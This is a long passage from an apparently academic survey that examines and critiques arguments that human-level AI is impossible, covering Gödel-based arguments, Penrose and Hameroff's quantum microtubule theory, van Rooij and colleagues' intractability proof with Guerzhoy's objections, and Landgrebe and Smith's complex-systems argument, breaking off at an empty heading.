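Suppose the ideal human mind can prove exactly the same arithmetic statements as some consistent machine. The machine's Gödel sentence is true, but the machine cannot prove it, so the mind cannot prove it either. To conclude that the mind is superior to any machine, one would have to show that no problem is absolutely unsolvable. Gödel was inclined to believe this, but he did not claim to have proved it.

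In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Koellner (2018) defines the mind as mechanisable if the mathematical outputs of the idealised human mind coincide with those of some idealised finite machine. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), he shows that Penrose's new argument needs notions of truth and provability that can apply to sentences containing those same notions. He constructs a system with such notions, called DTK, and proves that Gödel's either-or conclusion holds in it but Penrose's argument fails.

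The idealisation matters because an ideal mathematician never dies or runs out of paper, whereas a real one makes a finite number of statements, and for any finite list, some program will print it. When the philosopher Tim Maudlin made an objection along these lines, Penrose called it unreasonable because a program that stored replies to every possible series of questions would be exponentially larger than the person it imitated, and whoever wrote it would already need to know the right answers. These are good reasons not to build such a program, but they don't show that a real person's behaviour is beyond every program.

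### New theorems about AI systems

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) revive this style of argument for modern AI in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*. They prove that no AI system can be accurate, be trusted and have human-level reasoning all at once. Under their strict definitions, an accurate system never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer. People trust a system if they assume it is accurate. A system has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving each problem to which a person has a provably correct solution.

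The simplest version of their proof adapts the halting problem argument. A program asks an AI system, A, whether the program itself always stops. If A answers yes, the program loops forever; otherwise, it stops at once. An accurate A must decline to answer, but anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove in a few lines that the program stops.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove a related result that includes a time limit. For a network of any size, they construct a question about whether one point can be reached from another. An accurate, trusted system needs nearly as many steps as the size of the network to answer it, but a person can prove the answer in a few lines. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for systems whose stated probabilities need only be within 0.25 of the true ones, so the problem does not come solely from requiring perfect accuracy.

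People have the advantage in these cases because they are allowed to assume that A is accurate. A machine allowed to assume that Vatsal Sharan is never wrong would have the same advantage over him. Panigrahy and Sharan say that their goal differs from that of Lucas and Penrose, and that they are not trying to show a gap between people and every AI system.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, uses a version of Gödel's theorem to argue that there are truths no AI system can verify. He grants that this limits AI "in ways similar to humans", and adds that AI systems may still prove things nobody has yet discovered.

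In the draft *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, the independent researcher Buono (2026) makes the bolder claim that no consistent and sufficiently expressive finite system can originate the theorem that it has limits, although it can understand the theorem if someone else supplies it. He applies this claim to language models, legal systems and economic models. If a human brain is a finite system in his sense, the claim also applies to people.

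The proof has problems too. Buono assumes that a program can always determine whether a statement follows from the system's rules, because it can list every derivation. But no program can do this for every statement in a system strong enough for Gödel's theorem to apply, for the same reason that no program can solve the halting problem. Buono also holds that rules which act on one expression at a time cannot yield conclusions about the system as a whole. Ordinary arithmetic is a counterexample, since it contains a proof that if arithmetic is consistent, its Gödel sentence cannot be proved in arithmetic.

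### Quantum processes in the brain

If Penrose were right about the logic, something in the brain would do what no Turing machine can simulate. Known quantum theory would not explain this, because Deutsch's universal quantum computer can compute no function of whole numbers that a Turing machine cannot. Penrose therefore looks to an undiscovered theory.

Penrose starts from superposition, a quantum state that combines several alternatives, such as a particle being in two places at once. Standard quantum theory has no agreed account of how superpositions turn into the single outcomes we observe. Penrose proposes that when the alternatives involve different arrangements of mass, and so different shapes of space and time, the superposition is unstable and collapses by itself. The greater the gravitational difference between the alternatives, the sooner it collapses. He and the anaesthesiologist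 Stuart Hameroff suggested that the brain uses such collapses in microtubules, protein tubes about 25 nanometres wide that help give cells their structure.

For this proposal to explain what Penrose wants it to explain, several things have to be true:

- Superpositions in a warm, wet brain last long enough to affect neurons.
- They collapse because of gravity, in the way that he describes.
- The outcome follows a rule that no Turing machine can calculate, rather than being random.
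- Neurons use these outcomes in reasoning.

Most of the argument has been about how long superpositions could last. Collisions with surrounding molecules destroy them, a process called decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that this would take between 10^-20 and 10^-13 seconds in the brain, the longest time being for microtubules. The relevant activity in neurons takes roughly a thousandth to a tenth of a second, so the superpositions would vanish at least ten billion times too fast to affect it.

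Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different kind of superposition, whose alternatives were much further apart than those in their theory. Using his method with their own assumptions, they calculated that the superposition would last 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds. They suggested that ordered water around the microtubules might make it last a thousand times longer, which would be long enough for their theory. Even without the effect of the water, the two estimates differ by a factor of at least a hundred million. Both depend heavily on a model of conditions inside the cell, so measurements would be better evidence than either.

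In 2023 researchers at Princeton and elsewhere reported that energy from absorbed ultraviolet light travelled about 6.6 nanometres through microtubules, further than expected, and that two anaesthetics shortened the distance. In 2024 Nathan Babcock and colleagues found that the protein units glowed more efficiently once they had joined into microtubules. This fits a prediction that large networks of light-absorbing molecules in the protein would emit light collectively, a quantum effect.

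In another 2024 experiment, Sana Khan and colleagues at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that binds to microtubules and stabilises them, and then an anaesthetic gas. The rats took about 69 seconds longer on average to lose consciousness than they did without the drug. This suggests that microtubules play some part in how the anaesthetic works. But neurons also use microtubules to transport material and keep their shape, so the result doesn't require a quantum explanation.

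None of these experiments detected a superposition in a living neuron that lasted long enough to influence its firing. The light effects end within billionths of a second. The experiments also did not test whether gravity causes collapse. Physicists working under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy did look for the faint radiation that one simple version of gravitational collapse should produce. In 2020 they reported finding none, which rules out that version but not every version that Penrose might accept.

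The claim that the outcomes are non-computable has the least support, although the argument from Gödel's theorem depends on it. Penrose notes that a closely related proposal by other physicists makes collapse entirely random, and a computer with a source of random numbers could simulate that. He calls his own reasons for expecting a non-computable theory "admittedly far from conclusive". Even an experiment that found long-lived superpositions throughout the brain would not show whether the outcomes are computable.

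### Building with the same physics

Even if every part of Penrose's proposal is correct, Chalmers's earlier reply that engineers could try to use the same processes as the brain still applies. McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, summarises Penrose as holding that nobody can construct artificial minds without new physics. This leaves open whether people could construct them with new physics.

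Physicists might have advantages over evolution. A brain would have to protect its superpositions at 37 °C in salty water, whereas physicists can use vacuum chambers and extreme cold. In 2021 a group in Beijing estimated that a single trapped ion could preserve a quantum state for more than an hour. Controlling one ion is far easier than building a mind, but the result suggests that quantum states can be protected outside living cells, and protected better there.

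Lucas made a similar concession at the end of his paper. He wrote that a sufficiently complicated system of valves and relays might one day answer Gödel's question correctly, and that people would then have a way to create minds besides having children. He would not call such a system a machine, because nobody could work out what it would do from its parts and their initial state. But people would have built it, and it would do what a mind does, so it could still be human-level AI. Neither Lucas nor Penrose has described a process that brains can use but that nothing people build ever could.

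## Testing a limit drawn from the difficulty of learning

A program that matches human thinking might exist and still be impossible to find. Most AI systems now get their abilities by learning from data, and van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved that nobody could produce human-level cognition this way with any realistic amount of time and data. They rely on complexity theory, the study of how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. Unlike Lucas and Penrose, they don't credit human minds with a power that computers lack.

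### What makes a problem hard

Complexity theorists call a method fast if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n^2. They call a problem tractable if a fast method solves it. A method that needs 2^n steps is not fast. For n = 100, n^2 is 10,000 and 2^n is about 10^30.

Quanta Magazine (2023) uses sudoku to explain the difference between checking a solution and finding one. Checking a completed grid is easy, but completing one may take a lot of trial and error. Problems with solutions that are quick to check belong to a class called NP, and those that are also quick to solve belong to a class called P. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ. If they were the same, fast methods would exist for solving enormous sudokus, breaking modern encryption and proving mathematical theorems, and most experts doubt that such methods exist.

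A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Researchers usually prove this with a reduction, which shows that a fast method for the new problem would also give one for a problem already known to be NP-hard.

For example, dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal totals is NP-hard. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, and that they are the baking times, in minutes, of five cakes. The times add up to 32 minutes, so a baker with two ovens that each hold one cake can finish in 16 minutes only if both ovens are busy the whole time. Any schedule that achieves this also divides the numbers equally, with 10 and 6 in one oven and 3, 5 and 8 in the other. A fast method for scheduling any set of cakes could therefore also divide any list of numbers quickly, so scheduling the ovens is NP-hard too.

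NP-hardness concerns methods that have to work in every case, including the worst. Most bakers face easier cases, and if every cake takes ten minutes, the schedule is trivial.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like AI by machine learning under ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect examples of what people do in different situations, without errors or bias, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The proof also grants that human cognition is a form of computation, so a suitable program is certain to exist.

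They call Ingenia's problem AI-by-Learning, and define it with these symbols:

- s is a situation, written as a string of n binary digits, and b is a behaviour.
- D is the distribution, which gives the probability of each pair of situation and behaviour. Ingenia sees only samples from it.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that people might display in situation s.
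- A is the AI, an algorithm that responds to s with the behaviour A(s). Its program can be at most K digits long.

Ingenia has to find a program that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a situation drawn at random from D. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing, which is 1 per cent if people might do any of 10 things out of 1,000. The term ε(n) is the margin by which A must beat guessing, and δ(n) is the probability that the training works. Both can be tiny and can shrink as situations get longer, provided they eventually stay above 1/n^d for some fixed d.

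This is a very low standard. If guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time, an AI that does something human-like 2 per cent of the time could meet it. The test situations also come from the same distribution as the training examples, so Ingenia doesn't have to account for changes in the world.

With unlimited time, Ingenia could try every program of up to K digits and keep the one that did best on the examples. But there are about 2 × 10^301 programs of up to 1,000 digits, and modern AI systems are far longer than 1,000 digits. The theorem is meant to show that no method can reliably avoid this kind of exponential growth in the search.

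### How the proof works

The reduction starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples that pair a string of n binary digits with an answer, 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a small, fast program gets every answer right, or no small program has a success rate above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. If c is 1/2 and the strings have 10,000 digits, a small program in the second case can beat a coin toss by at most 1/2^100.

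Telling such different cases apart sounds easy. However, the output of a good cipher looks random to anyone without the key, even though a short program produced it. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard. van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some fast learning method, M, solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations and its answers as behaviours, and give the examples to M.
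3. M produces a program. Test that program on fresh examples and count how often it is right.
4. Repeat this many times, because M may succeed only occasionally, and keep the best program. If M works once in 100 attempts, 500 attempts leave less than a 1 per cent chance that it never works.
5. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist, because otherwise no small program could do so well. If it doesn't, conclude that there is no perfect program.
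6. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. If P and NP differ in the way most experts believe, that is impossible, so M does not exist.

The authors conclude that creating human-like or human-level AI by learning from data is possible in principle but provably infeasible. They expect any system built in the next few decades to be a "decoy" that looks human-like in casual use but fails in a huge number of other situations. They say the same of systems for a single broad ability, such as language or reasoning. They argue that building a mind from separately learned parts would not help, because a fast way of making and joining the parts would also be a fast way of making the whole.

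### Whose behaviour is in the data?

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects to the second step of the proof. The proof assumes that M can learn from human behaviour, but it gives M examples from any distribution that a fast procedure can sample, and these may have nothing to do with people. A method could work very well on human behaviour and fail on those examples.

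The authors could say that M has to work for every such distribution, as the appendix to their paper requires. The proof then works, but AI-by-Learning becomes the problem of learning any rule that a fast program can follow, so the result no longer concerns human cognition in particular. Guerzhoy points out that computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some of those rules can't be learned in a reasonable time.

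He shows the problem by replacing "human behaviour" in the theorem with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a large collection of pictures that researchers use to test image recognition. Every step of the proof stays the same, so it would show that learning to classify those pictures is intractable, but a neural network learned to do it well in 2012.

Guerzhoy has a simpler example, which is deciding whether the average brightness of an image is above or below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255. This is easy to learn for images of any size, but the same substitution would "prove" that it is intractable. The example therefore avoids a reply that a defender could make about ImageNet, that it is only one fairly small task and the theorem concerns what happens as situations become more complex.

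The mistake is to treat the difficulty of the worst case as the difficulty of a particular case. Guerzhoy makes the comparison with satisfiability, the problem of meeting a list of conditions that each contain one or more alternatives. Suppose a host has conditions such as "Ann or Bob must come" and "Ann must stay away or Cara must come". If Ann stays away, Bob has to come, and if she comes, Cara has to come too. When no condition has more than two alternatives, the problem is easy, because the host can follow these consequences until the list works out or produces a contradiction. When a condition has three alternatives, ruling one out still leaves a choice between the other two, and these choices can multiply. Satisfiability is NP-hard in general, but some guest lists are still easy to solve.

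Guerzhoy says that nobody has proved human behaviour to be one of the hard cases, though he doesn't claim to have shown that it is an easy one. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, chess players nearly always make legal moves, and people seldom produce random strings of letters.

### A hundred questions

Structure matters because every learning method needs assumptions. Suppose each situation has 100 yes-or-no features, and the learner has to predict whether the right response is yes or no. There are 2^100 possible situations, or about 10^30. A learner that has seen a trillion examples has seen almost none of them, so it has to rely on assumptions to predict the rest.

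For every rule that fits a set of examples and gives the answer yes in a new situation, another rule fits them equally well and gives the answer no. If all possible rules are equally likely, no method can predict the new answer better than a coin toss. This is the main idea behind the no-free-lunch theorems.

Now suppose the learner assumes that the answer depends on just one feature. That leaves 200 rules, because each of the 100 features can count for yes or for no. If the assumption is true and the features vary at random, each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong rules. After fifteen examples, the chance that any wrong rule survives is below 1 per cent, so the learner can then give the right answer in 10^30 situations.

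An assumption of this kind is an inductive bias, which makes a learning method prefer some patterns over others. The network that succeeded on ImageNet in 2012 looked for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, so it didn't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner. That bias suits photographs but could be useless for predicting share prices.

Some simple rules are very hard to learn with the wrong bias. Suppose the answer is yes whenever an odd number of the features in a secret group are present. A nearly correct guess at the group does no better than a coin toss, so the learner can't tell that it is close. *The subset parity learning problem* describes a theorem showing that training by small adjustments, which most modern AI uses, can't find a large secret group in a practical number of steps. But if the examples contain no errors, each one gives an equation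 about which features belong to the group, and ordinary algebra can solve these equations with slightly more than 100 examples.

How hard it is to learn human behaviour therefore depends on which biases engineers can find. Guerzhoy concedes that they may never find good ones, and says only that nobody has proved that they cannot.

### Could someone repair the proof?

A proof about people would need a mathematical definition of human behaviour, or at least of the features that make it hard to learn, and nobody has one. Guerzhoy considers avoiding this problem by looking for a part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. People can follow algorithms, including ones that scramble information so that nobody can work backwards from the result. If human behaviour includes the results of arbitrary algorithms, some of it might be as hard to learn as the worst cases in the proof.

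It isn't clear that people can follow arbitrary algorithms in their heads, since working memory is small. They usually need pen and paper for long calculations, and a record of each step would make the rule easier to learn. Many of the algorithms people follow also exist as computer code, which could be part of the training data. A test could leave out these records and code and ask a machine to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, but neither a machine nor a person could do that without the key.

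Even a repaired proof could not be limited to the one distribution that describes actual human behaviour, because Ingenia knows that a suitable program exists for it. A "learning method" that ignored the data and printed that program would succeed immediately. Nobody knows what it should print, but complexity theory counts only the steps a method takes, not the work of discovering it. The same is true of the halting problem, where some machine answers any single case correctly. A proof would have to describe a family of ways people might have behaved and show that no fast method can learn all of them. That could still be an important result if engineers could not tell which member of the family they were dealing with.

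Even then, NP-hardness concerns how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, and sets no limit at any particular size. A method that takes 2^(n/1,000) steps on a problem of size n needs 2 steps when n is 1,000 but about 10^30 when n is 100,000. To show that learning human behaviour is infeasible, someone would have to calculate how many steps it takes for situations as complex as the ones people deal with.

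### The authors' defence

The proof covers only distributions that a fast procedure can sample, a restriction that van Rooij considers significant, according to Guerzhoy. It excludes some bizarre possibilities, and human brains presumably produce behaviour quickly enough to meet it. But it still allows ciphers, random-looking strings and many other sources of data that are nothing like people.

The original paper mostly defends its result against the success of existing AI. The authors expected readers to find the result hard to believe, and they argue that AI systems seem human-like mainly because people don't test them rigorously enough. Careful tests do often reveal strange errors, but the theorem's standard is only slightly above random guessing, so a system can easily meet it while making many errors. Language models choose each word, or piece of a word, from tens of thousands of options,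 and they often choose the one that a person wrote. They also tend to predict better when they have more of the preceding text. Both facts are hard to reconcile with the claim that current systems fail to meet the theorem's standard even for language.

Van Rooij and Guest, who co-wrote the 2024 proof, restated its result in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in the journal *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. They write that the Sun will die before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. They also warn psychologists against using AI systems as theories of the mind or as substitutes for human participants. Those warnings can hold without the theorem, since a system might predict what people do without working as they do. The article's main text relies on the 2024 proof and does not discuss Guerzhoy's objection, which has since appeared in *Computational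 Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the proof.

van Rooij and Guest also see no good reason to expect a tractable account of abilities such as reasoning, whether from machine learning or from any other source. They cite *How Hard is Cognitive Science?* (2021), in which Patricia Rich, de Haan, Wareham and van Rooij study the problem of working out, from a system's behaviour, what process could have produced it. According to Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in Cognitive Science*, they proved that finding a short enough explanation can be NP-hard even with perfect data, although checking a proposed one is quick. The essay treats this as a serious problem for the idea that the mind is a mechanism. But a mechanism can exist even if it is hard to discover, and this proof too concerns the worst case. Scientists also don't have to rely on behaviour alone, because they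 can look inside the brain.

### Children and evolution

Children do something quite like Ingenia's job when they learn, largely from examples, to speak and behave like the people around them. They do it with perhaps 100 million words by their early teens, far fewer than a large language model needs. If no method could learn human-like behaviour from examples, children couldn't learn it that way either.

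A child starts with a human brain, which gives it a very good inductive bias. But children would do as badly as machines if they had to learn from arbitrary data. No child could work out which of 100 features belong to a secret group just by watching. Machines, like people, may do well on data that suits them, so the theorem doesn't show that people have an advantage.

Evolution produced the child's bias without any examples of human behaviour to copy, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to evolution. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) argues that if producing creatures that use language is intractable, and they arose through ordinary physical processes, then either P equals NP or the Earth was exponentially lucky. He thinks it more reasonable to doubt the widespread belief that P and NP differ than to accept such luck.

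This seems too quick. Observation selection effects make extreme luck harder to dismiss, because we could discuss the question only if intelligence had evolved, however unlikely that was. Guerzhoy's own objection suggests another, less dramatic possibility. Producing intelligent creatures might be intractable in general but manageable in the kind of world where evolution had to do it.

### Learning without copying people

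van Rooij and colleagues allow Ingenia to use any method, but they still define success as reproducing what people do. Human-level AI only has to perform as well as people. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from the rules and using no human games. It became far stronger than any person, and its moves often looked strange to experts. Chess is much simpler than the world, but the example shows that a machine can match a human ability without learning to imitate it.

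Brain emulation would also use different data: measurements of neurons and synapses, which reveal far more about how a person works than a list of situations and responses. Artificial evolution could reward success at a task, and programmers could build in knowledge that a learning method would otherwise have to discover. Any of these approaches may be infeasible for other reasons, but the theorem doesn't show that. It also leaves open whether people can learn to build human-level AI from data about themselves, because it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

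## Testing a limit drawn from complex systems and living bodies

Landgrebe and Smith's main argument doesn't depend on undiscovered physics or on how long learning takes. They hold that nobody will ever have the mathematics needed to build human-level AI. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, made the case at book length. They kept its core in the second edition (2025) and defended it again in their paper of October 2026. It has four steps:

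1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Nobody can construct an adequate mathematical model of such a system.
3. Computers can only run mathematical models.
4. So no computer will ever reproduce what human intelligence does.

An adequate model is one accurate enough for its purpose. Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. In a review of their book, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) lists the seven features they ascribe to complex systems. In such a system, the parts and boundaries change over time, different kinds of part interact in different ways, and several physical forces act at once. A steady supply of energy keeps the system from settling down, its surroundings keep changing what it can do, and tiny differences grow into large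 ones. Most of the formal argument depends on the remaining feature, non-ergodicity.

### A bet that is good on average and ruinous in practice

A process is ergodic if the average of some quantity over a long time, in a single case, equals its average over all possible cases. For a quantity X that changes with time t:

lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

The left side follows one case for longer and longer, and the right side averages over all the cases. Landgrebe and Smith's example is an idealised bottle of water at rest. Each molecule eventually moves through the whole bottle, so following one for long enough gives the same result as a snapshot of them all.

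They take a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters. A player bets everything on a fair coin, again and again. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average over many players grows by 5 per cent a round, because

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05.

After 100 rounds the average is 1.05^100, or about 130 times the stake.

A typical player, however, gets about as many heads as tails. A head and then a tail turns $100 into $150 and then $90. That is a loss of 10 per cent over two rounds, or about 5 per cent a round (the square root of 0.9 is roughly 0.949). After 100 rounds with fifty heads, the player has about 0.5 per cent of the stake left (0.9^50). Only about one player in seven finishes ahead. The average is high because a few players are extremely lucky. A player who gets seventy heads, for example, ends up with about 470,000 times the stake.

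The average would describe real people if they pooled their gains and losses. If a large group divided its total wealth equally after every round, each member's wealth would grow by nearly 5 per cent a round. *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024) makes this point about non-ergodic quantities in general, whose averages correspond to pooling and sharing among many individuals.

The gamble shows why planning by averages can mislead, but it is easy to model mathematically. A few lines of arithmetic gave the typical player's outcome, and a short program could simulate any number of players. Wealth is non-ergodic here, but the rule that produces it never changes. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, but say the example doesn't carry over to real complex systems because they lack such regularity. So non-ergodicity alone can't show that a system is beyond modelling. Landgrebe and Smith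 also need the claim that the system's rules or parts keep changing in ways no model can capture.

### When the future differs from the training data

Their argument bears most directly on machine learning. Training adjusts a system to reduce its average error on a set of examples. Low error on those examples reliably predicts later performance only if the later cases come from the same distribution. Engineers call a change in the distribution "distribution shift". A program trained to predict bus travel from 2019 records would have failed badly in April 2020, however many records it had.

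Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life is always like this. They call the training distribution D₀ and the distribution the system encounters in use D₁, and claim that D₁ will always contain something that D₀ lacks. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) quotes the book's description of this as a "constantly changing, evasive distribution" from which nobody can draw adequate samples.

Defenders of neural networks sometimes answer with a 1989 theorem that a network with one large enough intermediate layer can match any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as anyone likes. Landgrebe and Smith are right that this doesn't help much. The theorem doesn't show that training will find the right network, real inputs don't stay within fixed bounds, and there may be no fixed function to match.

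But distribution shift doesn't follow from non-ergodicity. Suppose someone picks one of two coins with different biases at random and tosses it forever. The process is non-ergodic because the long-run share of heads depends on which coin was picked and differs from the average over both. Yet a program that has seen a few thousand tosses can predict that share very well, because later tosses follow the same distribution as earlier ones.

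When something else does change, the training results no longer guarantee anything, but the system may still work. Human bus planners had no guarantee in April 2020 either, and they looked at the new figures and adjusted. A machine can also keep learning after it goes into service, which researchers call continual learning.

Ordinary training methods are not very good at keeping a network able to learn as its tasks change. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues gave standard networks a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of picture apart. In one experiment, accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, because the networks were gradually losing their ability to learn. When the researchers changed the method to keep resetting a few little-used units, the networks went on learning. Landgrebe and Smith are confident that no learning system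 will stay reliable under lasting change. The fall in accuracy gives them some support, but the success of resetting units suggests that at least part of the problem is the training method.

### Is emulation the only way to engineer intelligence?

The book's conclusion that no machine will ever match us depends on its claim, quoted by Rapaport (2024) in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, that "the only way to engineer" such technology is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. Rapaport, a computer scientist, objects that most AI researchers want to produce the results of thinking and don't mind if the process is different. For example, two programs can sort the same list by different methods.

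He adds that people often build things they can't fully analyse. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before physicists had a theory of thermodynamics. Simon points out that someone who does want an emulation doesn't have to copy a particular person.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that they never demanded a perfect copy. In their view, people can engineer something to meet a requirement only if they have a model that predicts its behaviour, and nobody has such a model even for a parrot that masters a new situation at the first attempt. Engineers do design bridges this way, but in machine learning they choose a training procedure and then run tests to find out what the result can do. Natural selection also produced the parrot without a model.

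They could still be right that nobody will ever model a brain adequately, but they give little support for "ever". Smith said in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) that doing so would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus. Rapaport notes that the book moves from "no known mathematics" to "no possible mathematics" without proving the second claim. The book compares human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine, which the conservation of energy rules out, but on future mathematics it appeals to the opinions of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who can be wrong about what their successors will discover.

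A model can also be useful without being exact. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, gives the example of spaceflight. The equations for three or more bodies that attract one another have no general exact solution, but approximations were good enough for NASA to hit an asteroid 160 metres wide from 7 million miles away. He admits that the stock market is much harder. The seven features don't show how closely a model would have to approximate thinking, which remains an open question.

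### How do brains manage?

Landgrebe and Smith remark that brains cope with non-ergodic processes unprepared, and they mean this to show what machines lack. But it also shows that coping with a changing world doesn't require an adequate mathematical model of it, since people have no such model of the economy, their families or next week's weather. Even a thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C through unpredicted weather, because it responds to the temperature as it changes.

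Simon asks what "cope" means. If it means doing as well as someone with an adequate model, people don't cope. They fail to foresee market crashes, and their best tools for dealing with hurricanes are computer models. If it means getting by with rough and often mistaken expectations, he sees no reason why a computer couldn't do the same. He finds the argument from coping mainly in an earlier paper, *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2021).

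They agree that the argument Simon describes is flawed, but reply that it is his and not theirs. They explain that people cope because they are complex systems themselves. They hold that every machine, including any not yet invented, is a logic system and so can't cope in the same way.

That answer would hold if people could build only logic systems, but this seems false. Simon mentions the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Its patterns can be so intricate that the only way to find out what happens is to run it. Training a neural network is also non-ergodic, since a run can get stuck with one set of values and never reach better ones. Landgrebe and Smith respond that such programs imitate only some of what complex systems do. But they also say that a nuclear reactor, which is a logic system while it works properly, becomes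 a complex system when it gets out of control. If so, something people built can be a complex system.

They could reply, as Lucas did about his valves and relays, that such a system no longer counts as a machine. But it would still be artificial and might match human performance.

Complexity also can't be what makes brains special. In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith counted all of inanimate nature among complex systems, and that includes things that aren't intelligent, such as rivers. To establish a permanent limit, they would have to identify which kind of complexity intelligence needs and show that no artefact can have it.

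### Skill that nobody can put into rules

Landgrebe and Smith also appeal to practical intelligence, which unconsciously guides much of what people do. They think nobody could ever collect the data to train a machine in it. Dreyfus had argued since the 1960s that rule-following computers cannot have such know-how.

Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, described how people learn to drive. A beginner follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. An experienced driver changes gear by the sound and feel of the car, usually without thinking about it, and might drive worse by trying to follow the beginner's rules. Dreyfus also argued that every rule has exceptions. "Change up at 20 miles an hour" doesn't apply on a steep hill, and a rule about hills would have its own exceptions. At some point the driver has to see what matters in the situation without consulting a rule.

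This was a powerful criticism of the AI of its day, which relied heavily on rules that programmers wrote by hand, but it is much weaker against machine learning. AlphaZero learned to recognise promising chess positions by adjusting millions of numbers, without being given a list of rules for doing so, and no expert could turn those numbers into advice for a beginner. The computer followed exact instructions for the arithmetic throughout, but none of them described how to play chess well.

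Data seem able to capture practical skill too. A robot can record the position of its joints and the forces on its fingers while it practises, even though a person with the same skill couldn't describe them. Such data are expensive, as Dettmers complained, but the expense is not a limit in principle.

Dreyfus saw that neural networks escaped his original objection, and he raised another. A network can generalise from its examples in many ways, most of which would seem bizarre to people. He suggested that it might need a body like ours, with similar needs and vulnerabilities, to generalise as we do. This may well be true of a machine that has to share human tastes in every detail. It is less plausible for skills whose results can be checked, such as chess or surgery. Even if a machine does need a body, engineers can try to build one.

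### The engine block and the coconut

A more recent argument concerns the ability to improvise. It uses the idea of an affordance, something that an object or place offers a particular creature. *Computational models of affordance for robotics* (Renaudo, Zech and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a coffee mug, which offers a person a drink, a mouse somewhere to hide and an insect somewhere to land.

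Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that algorithms can't discover new affordances. People use a screwdriver to open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can serve as a paperweight, a wine rack or the chassis of a tractor, and its corners can crack coconuts. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Nobody can list all the possible uses of an object in advance.
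2. One use doesn't follow from another. A paperweight only has to be heavy, and nothing about that reveals that its corners will break a shell.
3. An algorithm works by deduction from categories that its programmers fixed in advance, explicitly or not.
4. So it can't find a use that was not already implicit in those categories.
5. Organisms do find such uses, so no algorithm can reproduce everything that organisms do.

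They compare an algorithm's world to a set of toy bricks, which may fit together in endless ways, but only those their studs allow. A child with sticky tape and a knife can join the bricks anywhere and cut them into any shape. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, had already claimed that set theory can't describe affordances. *Naturalizing relevance realization*, a later article by Jaeger and other colleagues, makes the broader claim that no algorithm can fully capture how organisms pick out what is relevant to them.

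The main difficulty is relevance, not the lack of a complete list. A calculator adds numbers correctly without storing a list of all possible sums. A program could even print every string of letters in order of length, and it would eventually print every use of an engine block that anyone will ever describe, including one involving coconuts. But the program could not separate that sentence from the nonsense around it. Jaeger's later work is the better version of the argument because the problem is relevance.

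The third step is also doubtful. A robot's camera fixes which signals the robot can receive, but not how it must group them. The human eye also has a fixed set of light-sensitive cells, yet people form new concepts. Roli and colleagues reply that a learning program's possibilities are still implicit in its data, its design and the goal it was given. They say that any surprise shows only that we failed to work out what the program would do.

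That reply sets a very high standard for what counts as new. The engine block's shape and the laws of physics already implied that it could crack a coconut before anyone thought of trying. If nothing implicit in the starting conditions counts as a discovery, people may never discover anything either. Roli and colleagues would deny that physical laws fix what organisms do in this way, but they would then be relying on the claim that living matter does something no computer can simulate, and physicists have no evidence for that.

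### Robots that improvise

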